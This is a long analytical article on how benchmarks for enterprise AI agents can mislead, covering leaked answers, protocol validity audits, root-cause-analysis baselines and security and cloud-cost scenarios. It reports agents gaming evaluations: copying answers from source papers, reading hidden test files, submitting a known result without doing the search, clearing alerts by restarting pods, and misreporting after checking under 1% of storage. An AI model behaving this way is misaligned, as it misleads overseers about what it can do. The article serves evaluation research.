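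Public enterprise tasks are convenient to train on because they come with automatic graders, and a task and a grade are most of what reinforcement learning requires. In March 2026, Malay and colleagues released a dataset for EnterpriseOps-Gym with 649 tasks in its standard setting, each with the database checks that determine whether an agent passes. These checks also reveal part of the answer. For example, a query for a status of "pending" shows what the status should be.

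Companies sell this kind of practice. Surge AI advertises the training environments in its catalogue, *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf*, by citing gains on public benchmarks. Toloka, another data company, trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B on 1,540 enterprise tasks. The model's partial-credit score on the customer support part of AutomationBench, which tests work across simulated business apps, rose from 32.5% to 40.1%.

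Neither company's advertising shows that anyone trained on the test tasks. Some of what Toloka's model learned would be useful anywhere. It consulted the knowledge base before making its first change in 81.5% of held-out tasks, up from 49.6%. But Toloka reports that the gains came where its environments matched the work, so the higher score probably reflects both a better method and practice at similar tasks.

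### Answers within reach during the test

An agent may find the answers during a test even when the tasks are new and appear in nobody's training data. It can use anything its tools can reach and anything its harness contains, such as the demonstrations that led Princeton HAL to drop an agent's results.

To detect these leaks, researchers have to read the record of what the agent opened. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* for agents that search the web to answer medical questions. They matched web addresses to find search results that pointed to the benchmark itself. To find pages that contained the question without the answer, they measured the longest run of text that a page shared with the question. To find pages that contained both, they used a language model to judge whether the page gave the answer. On a set of questions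 that people had also labelled, the model caught 83.3% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms.

On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, the main agent's answers were right in 8% of cases before it opened a page containing the answer and in 90% afterwards. Finding only the benchmark's name or the text of the question didn't reliably help.

The effect on overall scores was much smaller. Wang and colleagues estimated that the agent's score on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam was inflated by up to 4%, but even this may be too high. Their estimate matches the difference between the agent's score on all the questions (24.8%) and its score on those where its searches never pointed to the benchmark (20.8%), and the two groups may differ in difficulty. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could add two points at most.

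Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without it, so it could answer almost all of the questions without the leaked answers. The number of leaks is therefore a poor measure of how much they raised the score.

Restricting an agent's search to curated sources doesn't always prevent leakage. Another agent, Valyu, opened no leaked answers on the same 100 questions, perhaps because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. But on a test built from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%. An office benchmark could leak answers in the same way if its makers took the test tickets from an archive of solved tickets that the agent can search.

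### From exposure to misleading credit

Agents can also gain points from unprotected files, predictable tasks and faulty graders. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat all these problems as failures of protocol validity. A benchmark has protocol validity if an agent can't get the score without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The concept is close to Zhu and colleagues' task validity, but Shao and colleagues add a method for examining individual runs and a measure of how much these problems distort scores.

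They describe the protocol as P = {E, I, S, V}. E is the environment, I is the information the agent receives, S is the scoring function, and V is the verification that the agent earned its points in the intended way. Flaws in any of these may remain even if the tasks are new.

A failure of protocol validity develops in three steps:

- **Expose:** the protocol puts information or control within the agent's reach that can raise its score without the intended ability.
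- **Exploit:** the agent uses it.
- **Mislead:** the agent gets credit, and the score overstates its ability.

One example comes from AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering tasks. A sorting network is a fixed series of comparisons, each of which swaps two values if they are in the wrong order. The task was to search for a network that sorts 16 inputs with as few comparisons as possible. The task's metadata identified a known network with 60 comparisons, and its construction was public (exposure). The agent submitted that construction, and its log contained no sign of a search (use). The grader gave it the full reward of 1.0 (misleading credit).

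An engineer who needed a sorting network would be right to use the published one. The score is misleading only as a measure of the ability to discover networks, which the task is supposed to test. The agent may also have remembered the network from training, in which case blocking its web access would have made no difference.

To measure the damage, Shao and colleagues define the "mislead gap":

G = S_exploit − S_intended

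S_exploit is the score with the shortcut, and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. If an agent scores 0.9 after finding an answer file and 0.4 once someone removes the file, G is 0.5. S_intended has to come from a real comparison, such as rerunning the agent after repairing the task. Shao and colleagues give no G for the sorting network because they had no such comparison.

They sort the exposures into five types. The last column below counts the 352 misleading runs from audits that traced every run's credit to its source.

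| What the agent can exploit | Example | Repair | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public source for the answer | An agent copied a software fix from the project's public history | Remove clues to the source or block access to it | 303 |
| Hidden test material | The finished code and the hidden tests were in the agent's workspace | Keep grading files in a separate environment | 36 |
| A predictable pattern in the tasks | The order of the variables revealed which ones caused which | Shuffle the order and vary hidden settings | 7 |
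| Feedback from the grader | Repeated error scores revealed the hidden targets | Limit what the feedback reveals | 0 |
| A flaw in the grading | An empty chapter summary received full marks | Check submissions and reset the system between runs | 6 |

The examples for predictable patterns and feedback come from outside these 352 runs. Shao and colleagues consider copied public answers among the easiest cases to detect. An agent that exploits a pattern in the tasks can submit code that looks ordinary, so the counts further down the table may be low partly because their method missed some cases.

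A score can mislead even when the agent exploits nothing. In the case of the empty summary, the agent read the chapter and stopped, and the fault was in the grader.

### The audit of 2,385 runs

Shao and colleagues built HackDetect, a tool that audits saved logs of agents' runs, called traces. It first reconstructs what the task asked for, what the agent was allowed to use and what it shouldn't have seen. It then picks out events that might matter, such as the agent opening a private file. A language model, by default GPT-5.5, judges whether each event exposed off-limits information, whether the agent used that information and whether the result earned credit. The model has to cite entries in the saved records, and HackDetect checks the citations before accepting the verdict.

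The researchers audited 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks. On Frontier Science, OpenAI's set of scientific research tasks, HackDetect flagged 331 of the 494 passing runs (67.0%), mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied from it. The flagged runs were about a third of all 960 attempts. The rates were similar for the two models tested, 65.0% for GPT-5.5 and 69.7% for Kimi K2.6, which suggests that the problem is in the benchmark.

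The AutoLab figure, 24 of 36 tasks (66.7%), counts every task with an exposure, whether or not the agent used it. In one of them, the agent had to write a fast program for combining two tables. The expected results were stored where it could have read them, but it wrote a genuine program. The paper's abstract presents both percentages as evidence of "exposures and reward hacking", which overstates the AutoLab result.

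Outside Frontier Science, HackDetect flagged 100 of 1,891 traces, or about 5%, and no benchmark had a rate above 21.7%. For five benchmarks, the researchers audited only traces that already looked suspicious, so the 5% figure isn't an estimate of how common the problem is.

The judge's reliability is known mainly from 53 Frontier Science traces that people labelled by hand. The agent had copied from the source in 38 of them, and the judge flagged 29 of those (a recall of 0.76). It also wrongly flagged two of 12 genuine solutions, so 29 of its 31 positive verdicts were right (a precision of 0.94). Because the judge missed nine copied solutions, more than it wrongly flagged, the true share of copied solutions on Frontier Science may well be higher than 67.0%.

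In the other three traces, the model had answered from memory without using any tools. Shao and colleagues treat answering from memory as outside HackDetect's scope, so a clean audit doesn't rule out that the answers were in the training data.

The precision of 0.94 also depends on how common copying is. If the judge flagged honest runs at the same rate, two in 12, on a benchmark where only 5% of runs involved copying, about four in five of its flags would be wrong. It evidently does better on some benchmarks, since it flagged none of the 820 traces in five of the sets, and its labels matched people's on all 21 labelled traces from MLS-Bench, a machine-learning benchmark. But it's hard to know how much to trust a low rate such as the 4.5% for DeepSWE, a coding benchmark.

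### How much the shortcuts were worth

Shao and colleagues could calculate G in five cases, and it ranged from 0.45 to 1.00.

| Case | Type of exposure | G |
|---|---|---|
| Empty summary in WildClawBench | Grading flaw | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench task | Grading flaw | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench task | Grader feedback | 0.835 |
| Test of causal reasoning | Predictable pattern | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science | Public answer | 0.447 |

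These are cases where a comparison happened to be available, so their range isn't typical of benchmarks in general. The EdgeBench paper itself reported two of them, and Shao and colleagues built the causal test as a probe. Frontier Science is the best guide to ordinary runs. Its traces that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, and the rest averaged 0.403. Those averages come from different runs, so part of the gap may have other causes, such as how persistently the agent worked.

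A shortcut raises a benchmark's average score by the shortcut's G multiplied by the share of runs that use it. If 5% of runs use a shortcut with a G of 0.6, the average rises by three percentage points. Large gaps in individual cases are therefore compatible with the small overall inflation that Wang and colleagues found.

### What carries over to enterprise benchmarks

The 15 benchmarks don't include ITBench or EnterpriseOps-Gym, and most of them test programming, research or web search. Terminal-Bench includes system administration and WildClawBench has long everyday tasks, but the researchers audited only suspicious traces from these two. Hy-CompanyBench is the closest to enterprise work, judging by its name, but the paper describes it only as an internal evaluation suite. HackDetect flagged none of the 60 Hy-CompanyBench traces, though the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

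The paper's internal suites produced only three flags in 981 traces. Private tasks may leak less because nobody has posted their solutions online. But several of the researchers work at Tencent, and a company may also be slower to find flaws in its own tests.

The 67.0% figure therefore can't be applied to enterprise agents, but the types of exposure are still relevant to them. EnterpriseOps-Gym's short tool lists give agents little opportunity to look up a solution. ITBench-AA gives the agent a command line and a folder of incident data, so it has more opportunity to find accidental clues.

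One of ITBench-AA's public tasks may contain a clue to its answer. Artificial Analysis and IBM describe an incident in which customers can't reach a web shop because a network policy blocks its front end. The policy is named "frontend-block-all-ports", so an agent that merely listed the policies would have a strong hint. They also report that models sometimes blame the software that injected the fault, so parts of the test setup are visible in the data.

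These are exposures in the sense Shao and colleagues use, but there is no evidence that they raise scores. An agent that blames the fault-injection software can even score lower, because the grader may count that answer as wrong. Researchers could measure G by rerunning the same agents with a neutral name for the policy.

### Private tasks and other defences

The usual defence against leaked answers is to keep some tasks private. ITBench at first published only a small sample of its 94 scenarios, reportedly 11. It has since released more, and ITBench-AA combines 40 public tasks with 19 new private ones.

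It is less clear whether the answers to EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA were available. Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) lists 1,117 tasks, and the benchmark's results page says some are private, but the table in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* marks the benchmark as not private. If the 649 tasks released in March are still the only public ones, about 470 are private.

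Other benchmarks are scored only on private tasks. Artificial Analysis runs AutomationBench on 657 private tasks. It also runs a legal benchmark from the software company Harvey on 120 private tasks, in a sandbox with no internet access.

Keeping tasks private makes it much harder to train or tune an agent on them, but it doesn't stop the agent from finding answers during the test. Artificial Analysis also keeps the 80 questions of its data analysis benchmark private, yet lets agents fetch web pages. Some of the questions concern trade statistics and government budgets, so an agent might find a published analysis with the answer. Tasks also become less secret with use, because testing a closed model usually means sending them to its developer's servers.

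The Kamiwaza Agentic Merit Index, which Roig developed for the company Kamiwaza AI, varies its questions at random. A program generates 30 questions from each of 19 templates about files, spreadsheets and databases, using new values, new files or both each time, for 570 questions in all. A template might ask for the total sales in a customer database, and a memorized total would be useless because the next database has different sales.

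Roig argues that this rules out memorization, and it does largely rule out memorized answers. But the templates don't change, and the paper's appendix prints all 19, so a developer could generate as many practice questions from them as they wanted. The index therefore doesn't protect against familiarity with the type of task.

Roig also found that newer models in the Llama and Qwen families didn't always beat older ones on the index, although they generally do on traditional benchmarks. Contamination of the traditional benchmarks would explain this, but so would a real difference between answering exam questions and processing spreadsheets.

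*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) takes a third approach, rewriting real software changes, office workflows and security cases as casual requests that a web search won't match. It also releases the tasks openly so that anyone can rerun and check them. Rewriting hides the question, but the original software change may still be public, and later models can train on the released tasks.

Releasing a benchmark's tasks and grader lets outsiders find mistakes that its makers missed. Zhu and colleagues were able to discover that τ-bench rewarded empty replies because they had both. If a private task has two defensible answers and its grader accepts only one, nobody outside the organisation can notice. Makers could reduce this problem by letting independent auditors see the private tasks, or by publishing the tasks after retiring them.

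### What separate public and private scores could reveal

If a model does much better on a benchmark's public tasks than on its private ones, it may have seen the public tasks or trained on them. ITBench-AA has only 59 tasks, so comparing the two groups would reveal only a very large difference.

Suppose a model succeeds on about half the tasks. If each task counts as a simple success or failure, the standard error of the difference between its public and private scores is

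√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 19) ≈ 0.139

or about 14 percentage points. By the usual 95% standard, a difference stands out only if it is about twice the standard error, which here means some 27 points. A model that scored 60% on the public tasks and 35% on the private ones would fall just short.

The standard error of 14 points is an upper limit, because ITBench-AA runs each task three times and gives some partial credit, which makes the scores less variable. If the tasks' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the standard error would be about 11 points and the threshold about 22. More repeats wouldn't remove most of the uncertainty, which comes from having so few tasks. The benchmark would need about 190 tasks of each kind to distinguish a 10-point difference from chance.

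Artificial Analysis publishes only a combined score for the public and private tasks. On its *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page, GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56.2%, compared with a top score of 47% in May. If all 59 tasks count equally, that nine-point rise could come from a 14-point improvement on the public tasks and none on the private ones. An equal improvement on both could produce the same combined score.

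Even a clear difference would need careful interpretation, because the private tasks are newer and might be harder. Comparing models would help identify the cause. If every model scored 15 points lower on the private tasks, the cause would probably be that those tasks are harder, but if one model dropped much further than the rest, tuning or leaked answers would be more likely.

EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA has 649 public tasks and 468 private ones, enough to compare an agent's scores on the two sets. The standard error of the difference would be about three points, so a six-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance. Artificial Analysis breaks scores down by department but not by whether the tasks are public.

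## Whether the scenarios resemble the real work

A task can be new and free of leaks and still be a poor test of reasoning if a much simpler method can solve it. One way to check is to run the simplest plausible method on the same tasks. Researchers have done this for root cause analysis in IT operations. They have less evidence for security and cloud cost, and most of it comes from the design of the scenarios.

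### A rule that counts alerts

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, tested a rule called SimpleRCA (RCA stands for root cause analysis). It checks every service in a failing application for warning signs and blames the service with the most. It raises alerts from three kinds of data:

- **Metrics:** a value is far above its usual range, for example more than three standard deviations above its average.
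- **Traces:** the service's slowest requests take several times as long as normal.
- **Logs:** the number of messages containing words such as "ERROR" or "FAIL" jumps.

Suppose a shop's payment service normally uses 20% of its processor, with a standard deviation of three points, so the alert threshold is 29%. Someone injects a program that hogs the processor, and use rises to 90%. The payment service triggers two alerts, one for processor use and one for slow requests, while the checkout service, which calls it, triggers only an alert for slow requests. The rule correctly identifies the payment service as the cause without using any information about which service calls which.

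Now suppose the fault is a bad network connection that loses most requests to the payment service. The few that arrive go through at normal speed, so the payment service gets no alerts. The checkout service waits, retries and logs many errors, so the rule wrongly identifies it as the cause. To diagnose this correctly, an agent has to know that checkout depends on payment and consider that the service with the most errors may not be the source of the fault.

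Fang and colleagues compared SimpleRCA with published methods on 11 datasets from four public benchmarks. The scores below are top-1 accuracy, the share of failures in which a method's first choice is the true cause.

| Dataset | Published method | Its accuracy | SimpleRCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCAEval (average of six) | BARO | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Nezha, Train Ticket | Nezha | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Nezha, Online Boutique | Nezha | 0.93 | 0.91 |
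| AIOps-2021 | ART | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Eadro, Train Ticket | Eadro | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Eadro, Social Network | Eadro | 0.97 | 0.83 |

SimpleRCA won on seven datasets and came within 0.1 on two others. Fang and colleagues attribute its clear losses on the two Eadro datasets to strong similarities between Eadro's training and test failures. The RCAEval comparison probably favors SimpleRCA, since BARO uses only metrics while SimpleRCA also uses logs and traces.

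Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) separately found much the same thing in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, which reran 16 methods on 11 systems from three benchmark families. On several systems, a simple rule or a baseline supplied with the benchmark beat every published method. One of their rules simply treats whichever metric has moved furthest from its normal level as the cause. They also found that small technical choices can change scores a great deal. On one application, BARO scored 0.96 with one of the two data tables that RCAEval supplies and 0.58 with the other. Fang and colleagues took the published methods' scores from the original papers, so some of the gaps in the table may come from choices like this.

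### Why the rule works

Fang and colleagues sorted 737 failures from these datasets by where the strongest symptoms appeared. In 68% of them, only the service with the injected fault had pronounced symptoms, such as a metric at twice its normal level. In 14%, another service had stronger symptoms than the faulty one. These are the only cases in which a solver clearly has to reason back from a symptom to its cause. In the remaining 18%, no service had pronounced symptoms.

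Faults also have little room to spread in these applications. In seven of the 12 datasets surveyed, a request passes through at most two or three levels of services. RCAEval's version of Train Ticket, a demonstration booking site, has 69 services, but requests from the simulated customers reach only 27. Nezha's version receives about one request every eight seconds. Most of the datasets also contain only one or two broad classes of fault, or are dominated by one class.

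### A harder set of failures

Fang and colleagues built a harder benchmark by injecting 9,152 faults into a 50-service version of Train Ticket with busier and more varied traffic. They kept only the 1,430 faults (15.6%) that customers would have noticed, as measured by failed or slow requests at the points where customers enter the system.

Many of the rest had no effect for ordinary reasons. Programs meant to overload a processor were either too weak to matter or used so many resources that the operating system stopped them. Other faults were in code that no simulated customer used. A benchmark maker who skipped this check could label thousands of faults as root causes even though they had no effect.

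The 11 published methods averaged 0.21 top-1 accuracy on the harder set, and the best reached 0.37. Four follow maps of the connections between services, three are trained machine-learning models, and four use statistics or causal inference. The study is evidence about how easy the older tasks were, but it doesn't show how a language-model agent would do on the new ones because it didn't test any.

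| Method | Right cause ranked first | Right cause in top five |
|---|---|---|
| MicroRCA | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| BARO | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| MicroDig | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| SimpleRCA | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Average of the 11 published methods | 0.21 | 0.36 |

SimpleRCA's score dropped to 0.28, which Fang and colleagues take as confirmation that simple rules can't handle the new failures. But SimpleRCA still beat the average published method. It also put the true cause in its top five more often than any of the others, so an engineer who wanted a shortlist to investigate would do best with this rule, which just counts alerts. The new benchmark is harder for every method, but the sophisticated ones don't clearly do better on it than the simple one.

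### The right service without the right path

Language-model agents face a similar question on *OpenRCA*, the benchmark that Gopal and Krishnan used. It has 335 failures from three enterprise systems (a bank, a telecom company and an online marketplace) and more than 68 GB of monitoring data. *EviRCA* (2026) describes the agent supplied with *OpenRCA*: one part plans the investigation, and another writes and runs Python code on the raw data. The benchmark grades only the final answer, so an agent could pass by picking the component that looks most abnormal.

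Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), many of whom also worked on SimpleRCA, tried to close this gap in *OpenRCA 2.0* by labelling 500 failures with the path from cause to symptom. Working backwards from a symptom is unreliable because many causes can produce the same one. The researchers knew which fault had been injected, so they could start there and follow its effects forward. In the shop with the bad network connection, the path runs from payment to checkout to the customers' failed orders.

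Eleven leading language models identified the exact set of root causes in only 20.7% of cases on average. They named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases, but supported it with a verified path to the symptom in 61.5%. The verified path was therefore missing in about one in five of the cases where they named a correct service.

Some of these were probably lucky guesses. In others, the agent may have recognized a typical sign of the fault, or reasoned correctly and left a link out of its explanation. The other four in five had a verified path, which is decent evidence that agents usually do more than pick the most abnormal service. Agents named a correct service 76.0% of the time but exactly the right set only 20.7% of the time, a much larger gap. They often missed a second cause or also blamed healthy services, and a grader that accepts any answer containing a correct service would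 hide these errors.

Coding benchmarks have the same problem. *DataTrace* (2026) cites an audit in which 0.5% to 23.2% of passing runs, depending on the model, reached a correct fix through a chaotic or unchecked process.

*A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) makes guessing harder by checking the evidence as well as the path. Its 103 cases have 661 checkpoints, nearly all of which include a number. To pass those, an agent has to match the measured value, not just mention that requests were slow. Three experienced engineers reviewed the labels for each case. But the paths are short, with three steps in 91 cases and four in the other 12.

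### Causes that the data can't reveal

A scenario can also fail in the opposite way if the monitoring data doesn't contain enough information to identify the cause. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis* describes three such cases from OpenRCA's banking system. In one, the labelled cause is high memory use in a database, but memory use was about 98% before, during and after the supposed fault. In another, 13 components behave unusually, and the labelled one is less unusual than many of the others. In the third, two servers show almost identical patterns, but only one is the official answer.

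Traversal sells a root-cause product built on a different approach, so it has an interest in the benchmark looking bad, and three chosen cases are weak evidence about the other 332. No one seems to have checked the three cases independently. The closest evidence comes from a different part of the benchmark. In one marketplace deployment, Gopal and Krishnan found unusual metrics in the labelled component in 69 of 70 cases.

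Causes that leave no trace, like the database with constant memory use, therefore seem to be rare in that deployment. But the check started from the correct answer, so it can't rule out Traversal's other complaint, that several components seem equally likely to be the cause to someone who doesn't know the answer. The general problem is plausible, because 18% of failures in the older datasets had no pronounced symptoms.

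The harder Train Ticket set may have the same flaw. Every fault in it affected customers, but the data may still not show what caused the problem. Almost every method scored close to zero on faults that shifted a computer's clock or returned random network addresses, and Fang and colleagues suggest that the data may not contain enough information to diagnose them. They also deliberately left some components, such as databases, unmonitored. Real companies have such gaps, but some of the low scores may reflect missing evidence rather than weak reasoning.

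To test fairly whether a case can be solved, benchmark makers could give experienced engineers the same data as the agent, without the labels. If the engineers independently settled on the labelled cause, the case would be sound. If they agreed on a different cause, the label would probably be wrong, and if they disagreed widely, the data would probably be insufficient. The makers could keep a few of the insoluble cases to check for leaked answers, because a model that matched many of their labels would probably have seen them before.

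### What is realistic about ITBench

ITBench resembles the real work in some important ways. Its agents work on live clusters with the monitoring tools that real companies use, their actions have real effects, and its fault patterns come from incidents at IBM. But its usual application, Astronomy Shop, has only about 20 services, no real customers and no engineers making other changes. Agents also typically face one injected fault in an otherwise healthy system.

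Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, criticize how ITBench injects faults. They have a rival benchmark to promote, but they know ITBench well because some of them helped build it. Six of the 36 ITBench operations scenarios they examined use Chaos Mesh, a tool that produces symptoms such as lost network traffic. In those six, the application has no defect, so the only real repair is to switch off the tool. The injection programs also run where the agent can find and disable them.

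Clark and colleagues also cite a finding that a program which simply keeps restarting pods can clear the alerts in eight of 18 ITBench repair problems without fixing the defect, a shortcut comparable to counting alerts. After a wrong diagnosis, their own agents still repaired the system in 22% to 62% of runs, sometimes by applying a standard fix for the symptom and sometimes by seeing the first fix fail and trying another. Changing the fix in response to a failure is planning, even though the initial diagnosis was wrong.

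SREGym has 90 problems: 34 from ITBench and another older benchmark, 43 with similar kinds of faults in different applications or components, and 13 with new kinds of failures. The table shows the share of runs in which agents both diagnosed and repaired the failure, with no unrelated disturbances added.

| Agent | Older problems | Similar faults, new setting | New kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
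| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 60.8% | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| Stratus (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 63.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 57.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% |

Two of the three agents did better when similar faults appeared in other applications, and the third lost only about five points. If they had succeeded mainly because they knew the older problems or their applications, all three should have done worse. This is good evidence against the simplest familiarity explanation, although most of the other applications are also public demonstrations, so the agents may have known those as well.

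The new kinds of failure were much harder. When a disk returned occasional read errors, for example, Stratus and Claude Code attributed the problem to the application's code in every run and never checked the disk. They may have been unfamiliar with disk faults, or they may not have considered causes outside the application. Chance probably plays a large part in these scores, because the sample is small and Claude Code solved 48.7% of the new failures when the researchers added unrelated disturbances, compared with 28.2% without them.

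Kuvshinova and Jin (2026), in *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents*, found a more specific shortcut in stored ITBench incidents. In the Chaos Mesh scenarios, the labelled root cause is the object used to inject the fault, which the agent can see in the data. An ordinary company outage has no such object, so the agent would have only the symptoms. Some versions of the benchmark may count naming this object as a wrong answer.

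Kuvshinova and Jin's agent had an F1 score of 0.95 for naming root causes when its prompt included hints about particular fault types, and 0.70 without them. An earlier version had scored 0.68 with its hints, so most of the improvement came from the prompt. In an exploratory run, they hid the injection objects and asked for the first affected service instead, which the agent found in eight of 12 scenarios. This suggests it could often diagnose these faults without seeing the injection objects, but they ran each scenario only once and wrote the new answer key themselves.

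*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows that demonstration applications can still support a demanding test. It uses Astronomy Shop and two others, but makes the work more like a shift on call. About 60 faults occur in an hour, at an increasing rate, and around six are active at once. The agent receives a stream of alerts and has to work out which belong together. The mix of faults is based on a study of serious incidents at a large cloud service, which found that errors in code and configuration caused 39.5% of the incidents. Many of the faults therefore come from plausible software changes that have passed the usual tests, and the agent can undo or correct these changes.

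For each fault, let a, b and c be 1 if the agent linked it to the right alerts, located its cause and repaired it, and 0 otherwise. The score is

100 × average of (a + ab + abc) / 3

and the benchmark halves it if the agent attempts a forbidden action. An agent that recognized every fault, located half of them and repaired none would score 50. The best of the ten methods tested scored 41.3, and agents almost never completed a repair in time.

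That result probably understates what the agents could do in an ordinary job. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that sixty faults an hour is far more than occur in a normal shift. Each fault also disappears after four to 12 minutes, and the agent gets less than two minutes at a time to work, so it has little time to write, build and install a correction. Problems arise more realistically in SRE-Marathon than in ITBench, but their pace is less realistic.

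Some simple experiments would show how much reasoning ITBench requires. Jha and colleagues compared only language models, so researchers could add two obvious baselines, a rule that names the service with the most alerts as the cause and a program that restarts everything. They could also hide the fault-injection tools from the agent. To find out whether the scenarios resemble real work, a company could test agents on its own past incidents, giving them the data its engineers had at the time, and check whether the agents that did best on ITBench also did best there.

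### A frozen company for security work

*Open Security Benchmark* (Engelberg, Arenzon and Goldberg, 2026) describes a security test built from a frozen set of records about a fictional company. All three researchers work for Sola Security, which sells security software. The records fill 44 database tables modelled on eight sources, including Amazon's cloud platform AWS, the login service Okta and a personnel system. The fictional company comes in three sizes, with about 75, 400 and 2,000 employees.

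The agent has to answer 127 questions about who can access what, using one tool that lists the tables and their columns and another that runs database queries. Two language models grade its answers against a reference that contains the verdict, the matching people or items, and the settings that determine the result.

Seventy-seven of the questions each concern a single product. "Which active access keys are older than 90 days?" takes one query with two conditions, so an agent that writes correct queries hardly needs to plan. The other 50 each involve several products. To find former employees who still have access to AWS, the agent must use the personnel records to see who has left, find the same people in AWS, and check their access. The database has no record of which columns match, so the agent has to infer it.

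Even these questions don't need reasoning once someone has solved them. The questions and tables are the same for all three company sizes, so a file of 127 saved queries would retrieve the right records for each. Engelberg and colleagues can replace the company's data so that memorized answers no longer work, but they acknowledge that this doesn't stop developers from practising on the fixed questions and tables. They plan to add held-out tasks.

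Knowledge of the real products could occasionally mislead an agent. For example, one question asks which applications have a setting called "mfa_required" turned off. Okta applications don't have this setting, because Okta controls extra login checks through separate policies. Engelberg and colleagues acknowledge this simplification.

The paper's main text reports no scores for any agent, so we can't yet tell how hard the questions are or whether the multi-product ones separate good planners from good query writers. An early comparison of agents on the two groups of questions would help.

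Freezing the data is useful because every agent sees the same company, and "older than 90 days" always counts back from the same date. But it also means that nothing changes while the agent works, whereas in a real company someone may gain access halfway through an investigation, or an attacker may be hiding evidence. The benchmark also stops at assessment, so the agent never has to decide whether to cut off an account that a colleague may need. Engelberg and colleagues acknowledge that a fictional company doesn't reproduce the gradual changes and incident data of a live one.

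With a complete database, agents also don't have to decide how much to check. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (Goldberg, Engelberg et al., 2026) tested agents on 28 security questions about a real company's AWS accounts, which the agents had to explore through a command line. In one task, Claude Code checked 40 of roughly 5,000 storage areas and reported that no access policies existed, but 65 of the storage areas had a rule that let anyone read them. If the data had been in a frozen table, a single query would have covered all 5,000.

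Sola's product scored 0.549 for coverage in that study, compared with 0.340 for Claude Code and 0.281 for OpenAI's Codex. Coverage is the share of the three systems' combined valid findings that each system made, weighted by severity. A problem that all three missed therefore doesn't lower any system's score. The ranking is weak evidence because Sola designed the test and outsiders can't rerun it on the same accounts. The mistake about the 65 storage areas is more informative because it shows an agent generalizing to all cases from a sample of less than 1%.

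Open Security Benchmark has a second mode that comes closer to this situation. It presents the same records through imitations of the vendors' interfaces, so the agent has to issue requests as an administrator would. This mode currently covers only some of the eight sources, and the records still don't change.

### Why cloud-cost scenarios are scarce

Cloud cost has the fewest public scenarios of ITBench's three domains. *FinOps Agent* (2025) describes a prototype that gathers cost data and recommends savings, and reports that agents using good models did about as well as a human practitioner. Its metrics cover planning, carrying out the plan, choosing and using tools, and speed. They measure whether the agent followed a sensible procedure, but not whether its advice would have saved money.

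The shortage probably has practical causes. Bills reveal how much business a company does and what discounts it has negotiated, so few companies would publish them. An injected outage shows up within minutes and has a known cause, whereas a bad purchasing decision may take months to show. The best way to run a set of machines also depends on future demand, prices and how slow the service is allowed to become.

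A small example shows why a sound scenario needs all of these. Suppose each machine can handle 100 requests a second without exceeding the company's limit on response times. Demand is 200 requests a second for eight hours at night, 800 during the day and 400 in the evening, so the company needs two, eight and four machines respectively. A machine costs $0.10 an hour rented as needed or $0.06 an hour reserved, but the company pays for a reserved machine around the clock. The task is to minimize the daily cost while always having enough machines.

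| Plan | Daily cost | Enough machines? | Proximity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent eight machines all day | $19.20 | Yes | −0.14 |
| Rent only what each period needs | $11.20 | Yes | 0.75 |
| Reserve four, rent four more during the day | $8.96 | Yes | 1.00 |
| Reserve five and rent none | $7.20 | No, for eight hours | 0.80 |

The third plan is the best one that meets the limit. Reserving a machine costs $1.44 a day, while renting one costs $0.80 for each eight-hour period, so it is cheapest to reserve the four machines that the shop needs in at least two periods and rent the four it needs only during the day.

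The last column applies the formula that ITBench uses to compare an agent's costs with the best achievable ones. The plan that leaves the shop three machines short all day scores 0.80, higher than the $11.20 safe plan. A benchmark should therefore count savings only if the agent meets the performance limit.

Demand also has to change during the test. If evening demand later fell to 200 requests a second, the best plan would be to reserve only two machines, for $7.68 a day. An agent that had committed to four machines for a year would still be paying $8.96 a day. Whether that was a mistake depends on what the agent could have known when it signed. The scenario should supply past demand and a price list, and reveal future demand one day at a time. The agent should then be compared with the best strategy possible with the same information, because comparing it with a plan made in hindsight would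 penalize good decisions that turned out badly.

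## How scoring rules and agent software change the result

Even when a scenario is sound, an agent's score depends on the scoring rule and on the harness, the software that runs the model. ITBench-AA, the diagnosis benchmark that Artificial Analysis and IBM launched in May 2026, uses the same rule and harness for every model, so its scores can be compared across models. The same models could still get very different scores under another rule or in another harness.

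### Diagnosis from stored data

Each of ITBench-AA's 59 tasks is a snapshot of a failing Kubernetes cluster, with alerts, logs, metrics, traces and a map of the cluster's components stored as files. Every model works in Stirrup, an open-source harness from Artificial Analysis, with one tool for running shell commands and another for submitting the answer. The model has up to 100 turns to write a list of root causes, and it attempts each task three times.

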